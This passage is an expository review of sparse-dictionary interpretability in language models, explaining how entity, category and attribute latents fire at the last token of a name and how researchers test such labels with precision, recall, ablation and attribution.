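# Entity, category and attribute latents at subject tokens in sparse dictionaries

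## What a sparse dictionary shows at the end of a name

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which no one can read by eye. A sparse dictionary is one of the main tools for interpreting them. It is a second, much simpler network, trained on the first network's activations to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The members of this set are called latents, and many of them respond to things a person would recognise. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found one latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to monuments and tourist attractions in general.

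Names are convenient for studying latents because the facts about what they name are on record. Paris is a city in France, so anyone can check whether the latents active on the word "Paris" include one for Paris itself, one for cities and one for France. Whether all three appear depends partly on the model and partly on the dictionary's size and training.

### Why the last token of a name

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older model GPT-2). A common word like "France" has its own token, while "Mandelbrot" may be split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". Most names need more than one token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) uses a test set in which 87% of the names have two or more.

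For every token the model keeps a vector, here called the token's state, and a stack of layers changes it step by step. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's state at a time. Each layer only adds to a running sum, called the residual stream, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless a later update cancels it.

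In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Of the four tokens in "Mandelbrot", only the last, "t", has a state that can draw on the whole name. This last token, called the subject token, is therefore the obvious place to look for what the model has stored about the person.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, showed that facts about a subject accumulate at the last token of its name. They gave GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only prompts that the model completed correctly. They then projected the hidden state at that token onto the vocabulary to find the highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. They also measured what share of the top 50 words occur in Wikipedia paragraphs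 about the subject. In the upper layers, this share was close to 50% at the last token of the name, well above the share at the first token or at the token just after the name. They note that the projection is only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers.

Geva and colleagues tested where the facts come from by zeroing the updates to the subject token for ten consecutive layers at a time. Removing the early MLP updates reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while removing the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

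The facts then have to reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. On 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update at the final token ranked the answer first. At the subject token, the answer's average rank was around 1,000. So the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) select one fact from the many present at the subject token.

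*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Gemma 2, a newer family of Google models. Early heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads carry attributes from there to the end of the prompt. Some later heads, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls "subject heads", extract attributes of the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt, which explains why true but irrelevant facts appear among a model's top guesses. The subject token therefore carries a set of facts, most of them irrelevant to the prompt, so a good description of its state should have several entries.

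Later work found that the last token of a name does not, in general, hold the whole name. For each layer, Morand and colleagues trained a single vector that prompts the model to write out a name from the last token's state alone. Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names exactly this way, and 93% when it could also copy from the surrounding text. The 64% figure is somewhat conservative, because producing "New York City" from the state of "NYC" counts as a failure. The last token still holds names far better than arbitrary text, since the success rate for random three-token strings was only 9%. A name's frequency in the training text affected the result more than its number of tokens did, which suggests that the state at the end of a rare name contains less information for a dictionary to extract.

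The second revision concerns the early MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that the GPT and LLaMA families fit the account of Geva and colleagues, while in models built on Qwen (a family from Alibaba) early attention contributes more than the MLPs. Restoring the clean output of early attention in a corrupted run brought back much of the right answer's probability, but severing the same layers hardly lowered it. Only a blunter intervention, which zeroed updates over five consecutive layers, agreed with the restoration result. Choe and colleagues looked at the last subject token throughout, so their finding concerns which part of the network fills that token and does not address the choice of token.

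### From a state to a short list

Researchers use a dictionary instead of inspecting a model's neurons one by one because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are present at any moment. A dictionary meant to undo superposition therefore needs more directions than the state has dimensions, and it must use only a few of them at a time.

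The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It handles the state $x$ of one token in three steps. First comes the encoder, in which each latent $i$ has its own weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ and computes a score:

$$u_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

Next a threshold turns the score into an activation $f_i$. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The dictionaries that Ferrando and colleagues used have a JumpReLU instead, with a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent:

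$$f_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > \theta_i, \qquad f_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A latent fires, or is active, when $f_i$ is above zero. Last, the decoder adds up one direction $d_i$ for each active latent, in proportion to its activation, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

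$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, S(f)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises descriptions that aren't sparse enough, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Designers measure sparsity in different ways. Templeton and colleagues used $S = \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, an L1 penalty that includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions. Ferrando and colleagues give $S$ as the number of active latents. Some other designs keep only a fixed number of the highest scores, so they need no sparsity penalty.

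For example, suppose four latents score 9, 4, 0.5 and −3 on the state at "Paris", each with a threshold of 1 and a decoder direction of length one. The first two fire and the other two are set to zero, so the reconstruction is $c + 9d_1 + 4d_2$. The L1 penalty is $13\lambda$ and the count penalty is $2\lambda$. Training can reduce the L1 penalty slightly by shrinking the 9 and the 4 while the same latents fire, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this biases the magnitudes downwards. Replacing two latents with one usually lowers either penalty.

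A latent gets its label after training, when a person or another model looks at the texts on which it fires. The training loss has no term for cities or people.

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has, and its L0 is the average number active on a token, so a lower L0 means sparser descriptions. Latents that never fire are called dead, and the rest are alive. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In all three, L0 was below 300, which for the widest is fewer than one latent in a hundred thousand. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of ten million tokens, and found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the number of live latents grew much more slowly than the width. A latent for someone whose name appears once in a hundred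 million tokens would probably count as dead under this test, even if it worked well.

The reconstruction is never perfect. In the same three dictionaries it explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the latents may miss up to 35% of it. If a piece of information is missing from the list of latents, the model may not have it at that token, or the dictionary may have failed to capture it.

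A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it reconstructs an MLP sublayer's output from its input, so it approximates a step of the model's computation rather than describing its state at one point. In both cases, a latent is a unit of the fitted dictionary, and the concept we name it after is our hypothesis about that unit. Shi and colleagues use "latent" where others write "feature" for much the same reason, since it still has to be shown that the dictionary's units match the model's own features.

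### Entity, category and attribute latents

In the sentence "She flew to Paris", an ideal dictionary could describe the state at "Paris" with three kinds of latent. An entity latent fires mainly on mentions of one person, place or thing, here Paris. A category latent fires on many entities of one type, so a city latent fires on Paris, Lyon, Tokyo and Lagos. An attribute latent stands for one property of an entity, such as being in France, and would fire on Paris, Lyon and perhaps the Eiffel Tower, but not on Tokyo.

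Category and attribute latents can be hard to tell apart, since "is a capital" could count as either. An entity latent is easier to distinguish in principle, because its label picks out exactly one thing. Templeton and colleagues' bridge latent is an entity latent and their monuments latent is a category latent. The bridge latent comes from the 34-million dictionary and the monuments latent from the 1-million one, so they do not show that a single dictionary represents one name with both kinds.

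These concepts form a hierarchy in which the specific concept implies the general one, but not the reverse. Anything that is Paris is also a city, for example, but most cities are not Paris. (Paris here means the place, not the Trojan prince.) If both latents were perfect, the city latent would fire on every token where the Paris latent fires, and on many others. Longer chains are possible, such as from Paris to capital to city to place. "City" and "in France" are not related this way, since Tokyo is a city outside France and the Eiffel Tower is in France but is not a city.

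Once the Paris latent is active, an active city latent is redundant, because a reader can infer that Paris is a city, but the loss still penalizes it as it does every active latent. The city latent cannot replace the Paris latent, because it leaves open which city is meant. This nesting of narrow concepts in broad ones leads to two effects. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over the direction of a general one, which then fails to fire where it should.

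### Testing a label

A label such as "city" is a claim about when a latent fires, which can be tested by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label. Recall is the share of fitting cases on which the latent fires. If a latent fires on 100 tokens, 90 of which name cities, its precision is 0.9. If 120 tokens in the text name cities, its recall is 90/120, or 0.75.

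Because the labels form a hierarchy, precision alone can mislead. A latent that fires only on Paris has perfect precision for "Paris", "city" and "in France". Only recall separates the three labels, since the latent misses every other city and every other place in France. Templeton and colleagues scored their latents for what they call specificity by having Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent matched its description. This measures precision, so a latent can score high even if its recall is very low.

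To measure a latent's recall, a researcher needs to know which cases fit and whether the model's state contains the relevant information. A probe can help with the second. It is a linear classifier, trained on activations with labelled examples, that predicts whether a property such as "is a city" holds. If a probe detects "city" at the subject token but the city latent does not activate there, the information was available and the latent missed it. However, a probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable.

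Testing whether the model uses a latent requires intervention. Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero, which removes $f_i d_i$ from the state, and the researcher measures the change in the model's output. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction, so that the new state is $x + \alpha d_i$. Both are fairly independent checks on a label because, as Bricken and colleagues note, the autoencoder's training does not use a direction's effect on the model's output. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret, since other active latents may carry the same information. Steering can be too strong to reflect normal behavior. Ferrando and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the whole state vector in the layers concerned. Steering at that strength can show what a direction is able to do without showing what it does at its ordinary strength.

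## Reading the latents that fire on one name

An ideal description of the state at a name would contain an entity latent, a category latent and some attribute latents. Templeton and colleagues give part of a real one. In their dictionary of 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, these five fire most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge":

| Rank | What the latent fires on | Kind |
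|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge itself | Entity |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages, such as Russian "мосту" | Word |
| 3 | Words in phrases involving "Golden Gate" | Phrase |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as German "Königin-Luise-Brücke" | Word, within names |
| 5 | Names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square | Category |

The last column is an interpretation, and it uses two kinds of latent besides entity, category and attribute. A word latent fires on a word whatever the word refers to, and a phrase latent fires inside a particular sequence of words. A model could have either kind without representing anything about the bridge.

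The latent for "Bridge" in names is a borderline case, because it could be a category latent for named bridges that happens to fire on that word. If it also fires on a bridge whose name lacks the word, such as the Rialto in Venice, it is closer to a category latent.

In the list, an entity latent and a category latent from the same dictionary both fire on one name. The other four latents seem redundant given the entity latent, just as a city latent seems redundant given a Paris latent. Presumably they improve the reconstruction by more than they add to the sparsity penalty. One likely reason is that the entity latent also fires on descriptions of the bridge that may not contain the word "Bridge", so it can't account for everything the model stores at that word.

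None of the five is an attribute latent, such as one for being in California or for being a suspension bridge. The dictionary does have latents related to the bridge's location, however. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model a picture of the bridge and discarded the latents that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top latent was again the one for the bridge. The next two fire on San Francisco's places and phone numbers, and the fourth is for landmarks and nature trails. Three of the top five latents for the text prompt were tied to wording, whereas the picture does not contain the word "bridge". The location latents may be further down the list for the text, since a token in this dictionary can have a few hundred active latents.

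The list of latents also depends on the words in the name. "Bridge" is the ordinary word for a structure like the Golden Gate Bridge, so word latents and category latents can both respond to the word itself. The last token of "Kobe Bryant" doesn't indicate basketball, so any latent for basketball players that fires there must depend on what the model has learned about him.

### From a list to a tested reading

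For any name, the researcher runs the model on a prompt containing it and passes the state at the name's last token through the dictionary's encoder. It is safer to sort the active latents by $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the vector each one adds to the reconstruction, than by the activation $f_i$ alone, because the decoder vectors $d_i$ can differ in length.

Each entry then needs a label, which usually comes from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. Looking only at those texts can miss weaker responses. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues therefore also sampled texts at random from bands of activation between zero and the maximum.

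Labels tend to be too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a unit from earlier work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the explanation "stop" a high score, although the unit did not fire on most uses of the word. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. Similarly, a latent that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge only in travel writing could easily be labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

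Contrasting prompts help to narrow a label down. Templeton and colleagues often found that the most active latents had to do with syntax, punctuation or specific words, so they kept only latents that fired on every prompt in a set and dropped those that also fired on "negative" prompts without the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a natural negative prompt is "The Brooklyn Bridge". If the labels in the table are right, this prompt should remove the latents for the word "bridge", for "Bridge" in names and for landmarks. Adding "Golden Gate Park" as a negative prompt should then remove the phrase latent and leave the entity latent. The choice of negative prompt determines which kind of latent remains, so another member of the category is a poor choice when looking for category latents.

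So far, each step concerns only when a latent fires. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher ablates it and measures the change in the output, usually as a difference between two candidate answers. Let $M$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a plausible wrong one (these scores, called logits, become probabilities in the last step of the model). A full set of ablations needs one run of the model for every active latent at every token, which can mean thousands of runs for a short sentence. Attribution is a cheaper estimate:

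$$A_i = f_i \,( d_i \cdot \nabla_x M )$$

The gradient $\nabla_x M$ measures how $M$ responds to a small change in the state in each direction. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every token, and hence the attribution of every latent. Attribution assumes that $M$ changes linearly as the latent goes to zero, so researchers often use it to pick candidate latents, then ablate them.

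A drop in the right answer's probability can also come from general damage to the model, so a stricter test replaces one concept with another. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses prompts about China's capital, currency and language. It ablates a group of latents for China, amplifies a group for Nigeria, and checks whether the most likely next tokens include the correct answers for Nigeria.

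### Strength of activation and effect on the answer

The list for "Bridge" is ordered by activation, which is a poor guide to which latents the model uses. Templeton and colleagues showed this with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". They measured how much each latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary affected the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer.

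The five latents with the largest ablation effect were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The prompt names Bryant and mentions a capital, but it does not mention the Lakers, Los Angeles or California, so the model had to supply those itself. By their labels, these three are entity latents, but in this prompt they work as attributes of Bryant, so a latent's kind can depend on the subject as well as on the latent.

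These latents would have been hard to find by activation. Ranked that way across the whole prompt, the Lakers latent was 70th, the California latent 97th, and the Los Angeles latent, which responds to the city's area codes, 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten with the largest attribution. Over this prompt and one other, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects, and activation about 0.12.

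A latent can fire strongly and still have a low attribution, because attribution is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the gradient. A latent with an activation of 9 whose direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a dot product of 0.02, has an attribution of 0.18. A latent with an activation of 1 and a dot product of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.5, nearly three times as much. Strongly active latents often describe the text itself, which the model may use for something other than the current answer.

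These ranks cover all the tokens of the prompt, and the useful latents need not be most active at the name. The California latent fires most strongly on text that follows a mention of California, rather than on the word itself. The prompt contains nothing about Bryant before "Kobe", so the Lakers, Los Angeles and California latents can reflect him only on his name or the words after it.

In the other prompt, 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', the two latents with the largest effect on the answer "sad" are active after the first "John". One, for wanting to be alone, is active from "alone" onwards, and the other, for sadness, is active on the final "John feels". Several of the most active latents fired on the marker at the start of the text, and others on "be" and "alone". Templeton and colleagues also found that ablating a latent mattered only at some of the tokens where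 it was active. A list of latents taken only at the subject token can miss later ones that matter more, so a complete reading lists the active latents at every token up to the prediction.

To check that the latents were specific to this question, Templeton and colleagues also asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers latents had the largest effects on the answer "Boston", followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues, in which the model gathers many facts about a subject and later selects the relevant one.

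Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other choices of wrong answer, attribution and ablation identified latents for trivia questions or geographical locations in general. They suspect that these latents steer the model towards naming a city rather than an empty continuation such as repeating the question. On some other prompts, the influential latents mostly described the input or the output and showed no intermediate steps. The ranks of 70, 97 and 162 therefore illustrate how far activation can mislead but don't measure how often it does.

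A broader test gives a similar result. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, and set ten latents to zero throughout the prompt. The latents came from a layer 9 dictionary in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for its Gemma models. When the ten were those with the highest average activation, the model still gave the exact answer 91.81% of the time. When they were those with the highest activation weighted by the gradient, this fell to 51.21%. Zeroing one latent instead of ten gave 94.79% and 80.45% respectively. The weighted ranking has an advantage because it uses the gradient of the same answer that the experiment tries to disrupt, and it may not carry over to a different question about the same passage.

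Other scores based on ordinary text have the same problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs on natural prompts determines the size of an intervention's effect, or even its sign. Natural prompts move the state in only some directions, so two models could give the same outputs on all of them and still respond differently to an intervention in another direction. Someone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient.

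Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents by a statistical measure of how important each one's activation was for predicting the output. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the state only a quarter as much. They picked the example after seeing the overall results, so the overall results are better evidence. Across four pairs of model and dictionary, the gradient predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases with any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. Part of the probe's failure may come from which tokens it reads, since a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt predicts no change from ablating a latent that fires only on the name.

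### How the list changes with layer and L0

Each dictionary describes one layer, so the same name activates a different list of latents at each layer that has a dictionary. Because facts about a subject build up at its last token over the early and middle layers, lists from the first few layers should contain more latents about the word and fewer about the thing it names. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the middle layer is the wrong place to look for some prompts, because most of the relevant computation happens before or after it. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

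For ten units at each of several layers in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) collected every entity that activated the unit and asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether they formed one concept. Units in deeper layers generally scored higher than those in shallow layers, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Looking up which other names activate a latent is a good way to check an interpretation based on one name. One unit in the study responded to a coherent group of entities around Hawaii and Honolulu, which a list of the latents that fire on "Honolulu" would not show.

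Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, has pages on latents for Bryant and the Lakers. In Llama Scope, an open set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a latent at layer 4 is labelled "mentions of Kobe Bryant". At layer 25, there is a latent for the Lakers and their players, whose decoder direction most raises the scores of "Lakers", "Staples" (from the former name of the team's arena) and "Bryant". At layer 29, the top words on Neuronpedia for another latent are "Lakers", "Los", "Bryant" and "Kobe". The three pages fit the expected shift from recognising a name in early layers to promoting related words in late ones, but each describes one latent over a large body of text, so they do not show which latents fire together on one mention of Bryant.

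The browser pages also suggest that entity latents may contain some of the missing attributes. One latent in a 131,072-latent Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 31 appears to stand for the basketball player LeBron James. According to Neuronpedia, the words it promotes include "LeBron", "King" (his nickname), "Lakers" and "Akron", his home town. If an entity latent's direction already contains the team and the home town, separate attribute latents are less necessary at that token. However, the promoted words are only a projection of the direction onto the vocabulary, and they could reflect words that often appear near his name.

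A language model usually writes the labels on these pages, including the one for Bryant, and they can be too narrow. The Lakers latent at layer 25 fires on 0.034% of tokens, about one in 2,900, which seems a lot for one basketball team, so it probably responds to other text as well. A single latent can also cover more than one thing. In GPT-2 small, one latent at layer 5 fires on both the Lakers and Bryant, according to its two labels on Neuronpedia, so readings from that dictionary could not distinguish the player from his team.

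L0 affects both the length of the list and what each entry means. Gao and colleagues used TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ highest scores at each token, so L0 is set in advance. The description of "Bridge" has 32 entries with $k = 32$ and 128 with $k = 128$. Training with a different $k$ produces different latents, so the shorter list is not the top 32 entries of the longer one.

Gao and colleagues found that when more latents were active in such dictionaries, simple patterns of words explained the latents less well, so labels became harder to write. But it was easier to find a single latent that matched a property from a labelled dataset, and ablating one latent affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens. These gains reversed when L0 reached 512 in GPT-2 small, whose state has 768 dimensions. At that density, many latents fire on a large share of all tokens, so a reader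 learns little about a name from seeing them fire on it. Most of the tests used general text and labelled properties, so they do not settle which L0 gives the best description of a named subject.

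## Latents for a single entity, and how common a name must be to get one

The first latent in the list for "Bridge" responds to one particular bridge. Templeton and colleagues found similar latents for people and countries. Their 4-million-latent dictionary has latents for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, and the 34-million one has latents for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Many of these fire on descriptions as well as names, which a latent for the name alone would not do. The texts that most strongly activate the Earhart latent include one about "her disappearance" during an attempt to fly around the world in 1937, and those for the Belgium latent include one about the Dutch-speaking north of the country.

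To tell whether a latent responds to an entity or only to its name, researchers need to test it on other things with the same name and on other names for the same thing. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, give examples of how the two can be confused without these tests. They trained a dictionary of 12,288 latents on a model that turns each sentence into a single vector. One latent fires on sentences about the Ramones, the punk band, and its members. Another fires on "Ajax", whether the sentence is about the football club, the warship or the hero of the Trojan War. A language model labelled a third latent "Rosetta & Rose Entities" and classed it as entity-specific. But the sentences that activate it most are about the software Rosetta and a school, Rosemont Elementary, so it seems to respond to a string of letters.

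The Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on text about the bridge in several languages. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every example they show, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

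The Wikipedia sentences are a small test of recall, and an easy one because each defines the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring recall on a larger scale, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias.

### How specific the bridge latent is

Precision was easier to measure. Templeton and colleagues applied their specificity rating to roughly 1,000 activations of the latent from the dictionary's training data. The four scores mean:

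| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the text |
| 1 | Related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the token where the latent fires |
| 2 | Loosely related to that token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |

Claude 3 Opus rated the texts with strong activations as fitting the label very well, and its scores fell as the activations weakened. Almost all of the strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the scores by hand. They chose this latent and the three others they tested because the labels were simple, so the results don't show how specific a typical latent is.

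Critics have objected that strong activations are a small minority. On one reading of the published plot, the median text on which the latent fires scores 0. If so, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is based on the latent's strongest activations and does not describe most of them.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They have also seen that setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a latent fires 100 times on the bridge with a strength of 10, and 900 times on other things with a strength of 0.5. Its precision is 10%. But an activation of $f$ adds a vector whose squared length is proportional to $f^2$, so the bridge firings contribute $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ and the others $900 \times 0.25 = 225$. The weak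 firings make up about 2% of the total, and dropping them would raise the latent's precision to 100%.

The weak firings may still be meaningful. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for them. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the latent may respond weakly to related ideas. Training may have failed to separate two concepts, or directions that aren't quite at right angles may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations.

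Interference could plausibly make the Golden Gate Bridge latent fire weakly on the names of other San Francisco landmarks. The latents closest to it in decoder direction include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio. If the model's state at "Alcatraz" points partly along the bridge latent's direction, the latent could fire there even if the model isn't representing the bridge. So an entity latent's activation on a name should be compared with its maximum. If the bridge latent fires at 3% of its maximum, that is weak evidence that the text mentions the bridge.

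### Which entities get a latent

Even the largest of the three dictionaries lacks latents for many concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet has learned. To find which concepts have latents, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. They had Sonnet write an explanation of what each latent fires on. A human rater then decided whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. For example, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail.

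The test can produce both false negatives and false positives. An entity latent with the sixth-highest activation counts as missing. A latent for physicists could pass if Feynman happened to feature in many of the texts that activate it most strongly, because the rater sees only the explanation.

Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched the 34-million-latent dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They conclude that the model has many more features than the dictionary contains.

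They then looked at how often a concept has to appear in text to get a latent. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. All were single words with few other common meanings, and ranged from very common to very rare. For each concept, they estimated its frequency in text similar to the dictionaries' training data and ran the test on all three dictionaries.

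Common elements almost always had a latent, and elements that the text rarely or never mentioned did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was similar in all four groups. It also depended on the number of alive latents in a simple way. If $f$ is the concept's frequency per token and $N$ is the number of alive latents, then roughly

$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) \approx g(f \cdot N)$$

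where $g$ is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of $f \cdot N$. The chance reaches 50% at a frequency slightly below $1/N$.

For example, take a city whose name appears once in 5 million tokens, so that $f = 2 \times 10^{-7}$:

| Width | Alive latents ($N$) | $1/N$ | $f \cdot N$ | Chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | About 1 million | Once in 1 million tokens | 0.2 | Well below half |
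| About 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens | 0.54 | Probably below half |
| About 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens | 2.4 | Above half |

Using the full width instead of the number of alive latents would give $f \cdot N = 6.7$ for the largest dictionary and make the latent look much more certain than it is. Templeton and colleagues expect that a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If learning a latent takes a fixed number of occurrences of its concept, the training text must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. With 12 million alive latents, a concept at the threshold frequency appears about once in 12 million tokens, so 1,000 occurrences would take about 12 billion tokens.

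The frequencies are approximate. The team searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal and presumably misses names followed by a comma or full stop. The search also doesn't count descriptions of an entity, though the entity's latent fires on those too. The study did not include multi-word names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", so the threshold could be somewhat different for them.

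### Why the threshold depends on frequency

Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. Suppose concepts follow this law, with frequencies $f_n = c/n$ for some constant $c$, and a dictionary has latents for the $N$ most common. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency $c/N$. This gives the observed pattern if $c$ is a little below 1. The law doesn't explain why a dictionary should have latents for the most common concepts rather than rarer ones, or why $c$ should be close to 1.

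Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a reason for the first. They assume that every state of a model is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, and they study dictionaries that are too small to hold the whole list. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents approximately recovers feature $i$ whenever

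$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$. The proof also requires the dictionary to have a suitable sparsity and the features to vary sufficiently independently of one another. Under these conditions, spending latents on common features is the best way to reduce the reconstruction error.

The guarantee is much weaker than the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the shares fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, a dictionary of width $m$ is guaranteed to recover a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ this is $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary four times as wide is guaranteed to recover only twice as many features. Under Zipf's law, $\alpha = 1$ and the exponent is zero, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the dictionary is nearly as large as the full list. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger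 share than the theorem guarantees. The theory supports the idea that common entities get latents first, but not the specific threshold of $1/N$.

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so they could not tell which dataset's name frequencies determine whether a name gets a latent. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, the frequency in the dictionary's training data determines which features the dictionary recovers, provided the model represents them at all. If this is right, a researcher who wants a latent for an obscure town could train the dictionary on text that mentions the town often.

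A dictionary with no latent for a particular town may still describe it with other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, so the reconstruction could still contain that information. A researcher who finds no entity latent at a name can compare the latents active there with those active at similar names before concluding that the dictionary does not distinguish them.

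### Whether the model has its own unit for an entity

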